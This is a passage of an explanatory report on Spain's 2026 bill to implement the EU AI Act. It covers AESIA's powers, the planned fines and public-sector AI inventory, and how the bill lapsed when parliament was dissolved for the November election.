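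AESIA needed a further Spanish law before it could impose penalties. The EU Act sets the maximum fines, but each country has to name its authorities and set the procedure, and in Spain only a law passed by parliament can define offences and penalties. *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) sets out the bill, which the government approved on 26 May 2026. Under the bill, AESIA would have been the main supervisor for uses such as employment, education and biometrics, sharing the work with the data-protection agency and the governing council of the judiciary. It would also have run a national sandbox, where companies can test systems under supervision. Fines would have reached 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for the worst offences.

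The minister Óscar López said when he presented the bill that regulation and innovation do not compete, and that Spain was the best example of this. He pointed to the country's two EU-backed AI factories and to ALIA, a public language model in Spanish. These projects show that a country can plan strict rules and still invest in AI. They are weak evidence that the rules do no harm, because most of the duties for high-risk AI systems had not yet begun to apply.

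The bill went beyond the EU Act by providing for an inventory of the AI systems that the Spanish state uses in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk. This came close to what the Catalan and Spanish groups had wanted. The ministry said it had added measures on public-sector AI because many people asked for them in the public consultation. But the inventory covered only the state administration, so it would not have included RisCanvi, which belongs to the Catalan prison service. There is still good reason, then, for Lafede.cat's separate demand for a Catalan register.

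Parliament never voted on the bill. It went to the economy committee on 8 June, and MPs had until 30 June to propose amendments (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). On 5 October the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an election for 29 November and dissolved parliament. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, reported for the public broadcaster RTVE that the AI law would therefore not pass. More than 300 other proposals lapsed with it. According to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), parliament will debate such proposals again only if someone reintroduces them.

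Without a Spanish implementing law, AESIA probably cannot fine anyone under the EU Act, although the bans still bind companies and the data-protection agency can still punish misuse of personal data. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) had announced that authorities could punish banned uses of AI from 2 August 2025, using the penalties in its first draft of the bill. Germany, which had promoted itself less as a leader on AI regulation, passed its own implementing law in July 2026.

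*La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) notes that a separate rule, which took effect the day Sánchez called the election, makes companies explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about a person's employment. This gives workers part of the right to an explanation that the 61 organisations wanted in 2023. The next government may also be able to create the state inventory without waiting for a new AI law, since the bill left the inventory's details to a royal decree.
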